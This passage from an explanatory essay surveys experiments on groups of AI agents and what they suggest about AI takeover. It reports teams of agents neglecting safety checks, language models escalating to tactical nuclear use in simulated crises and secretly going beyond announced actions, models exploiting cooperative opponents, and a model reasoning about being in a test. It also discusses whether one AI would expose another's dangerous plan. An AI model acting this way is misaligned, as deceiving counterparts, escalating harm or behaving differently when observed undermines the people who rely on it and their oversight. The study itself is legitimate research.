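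Teams chose less safely than single agents, and greater capability didn't reliably make the teams safer or less safe. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

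Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

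This is evidence against the assumption, made in some accounts of takeover, that copies of one AI will automatically act as a single agent. It also weakens the hope that one AI among many would expose a dangerous plan. If each AI leaves the warning to the others, adding more AIs may not make a warning much more likely. However, the agents in this experiment weren't hiding a plot, and AIs with a strong reason to cooperate might organise themselves better.

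Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any other agent's work, and to give the team a written safety specification.

Similar reasoning helps copies when they all need to do the same thing, but it can also make them fail when they need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents could ask to use resource A or resource B. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In one comparison, the agents in some groups all saw the same random number, while in others each saw a different one. The total number of requests for A hardly changed, but the different numbers led to more varied choices within groups,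 and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The experiments so far involve money, time and computing power. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models handle a conflict that could destroy both sides. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

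The models escalated far more than they settled. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation replaced its less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

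Threats rarely made the other side back down. After one model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. In low-level confrontations, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in the middle range of escalation it went further than announced 70% of the time. An opponent that trusted its early record would often have underestimated how far it would go later.

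GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It was restrained when there was no deadline, and lost all four of those games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, sometimes through sudden nuclear escalation near the end. This resembles repeated games in which cooperation fails because both sides know which round is the last. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different crisis stories, so the stories may explain part of the change.

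These games are a poor test of whether AIs would accept a deal that both sides prefer to war. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a compromise that spared both countries couldn't be a success for both. The side in the better position won any game that ran to the last turn. In some scenarios, a rising power was also told that its opportunity might not come again, which is a reason to strike early. An experiment closer to Fearon's model would score each side on what it had left at the end, so both could gain by avoiding war.

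The results also depended on the model. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. Payne also describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. Game theory usually assigns the same strategy to any rational player in a given position, but these models often behaved differently from one another in the same position.

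### Letting an agent choose between buying and taking

Losing a simulated war or going bankrupt in a simulated shop has no consequences for a model outside the simulation, and the model may be able to tell that it is in one. Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote as though it was in a simulation, including about what punishments the designers might have programmed. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs argued that nobody has established whether AI models can tell a test from real operations as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. If they can't, misconduct in a test is a warning about real use, but if they can, good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

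Language models have also learned from what humans wrote about the situations in these experiments. Hadfield and Koh note that the training text includes economics textbooks, and Payne suggests that Cold War writing about usable nuclear weapons may have influenced his results. When an agent avoids a price war, it may have worked out that this is more profitable, or it may be repeating familiar business advice. This matters for predictions because an AI that learned mainly by trial and error might not have the same habits.

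Few experiments let an agent take what it could otherwise buy, and this is the largest gap in the evidence for the dispute about takeover. The pricing agents could only set prices. The agents sharing a computing budget could stop each other's jobs, but they had no market where they could buy the capacity instead, and their victims had little power to punish them.

A test of Thompson's model could fill part of this gap. In each round, a strong agent would choose between buying a weaker agent's output, skimming some of it and taking everything. The game would have a known chance of continuing after each round, which would act as a discount factor. An agent that follows its incentives should skim when that chance is high and plunder when it is low, unless plunder also yields more in later rounds, in which case it should always plunder. If an agent held back when its incentives favored plunder,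 something other than the game's payoffs, such as its training, would explain its restraint, and an AI with different training might not hold back.
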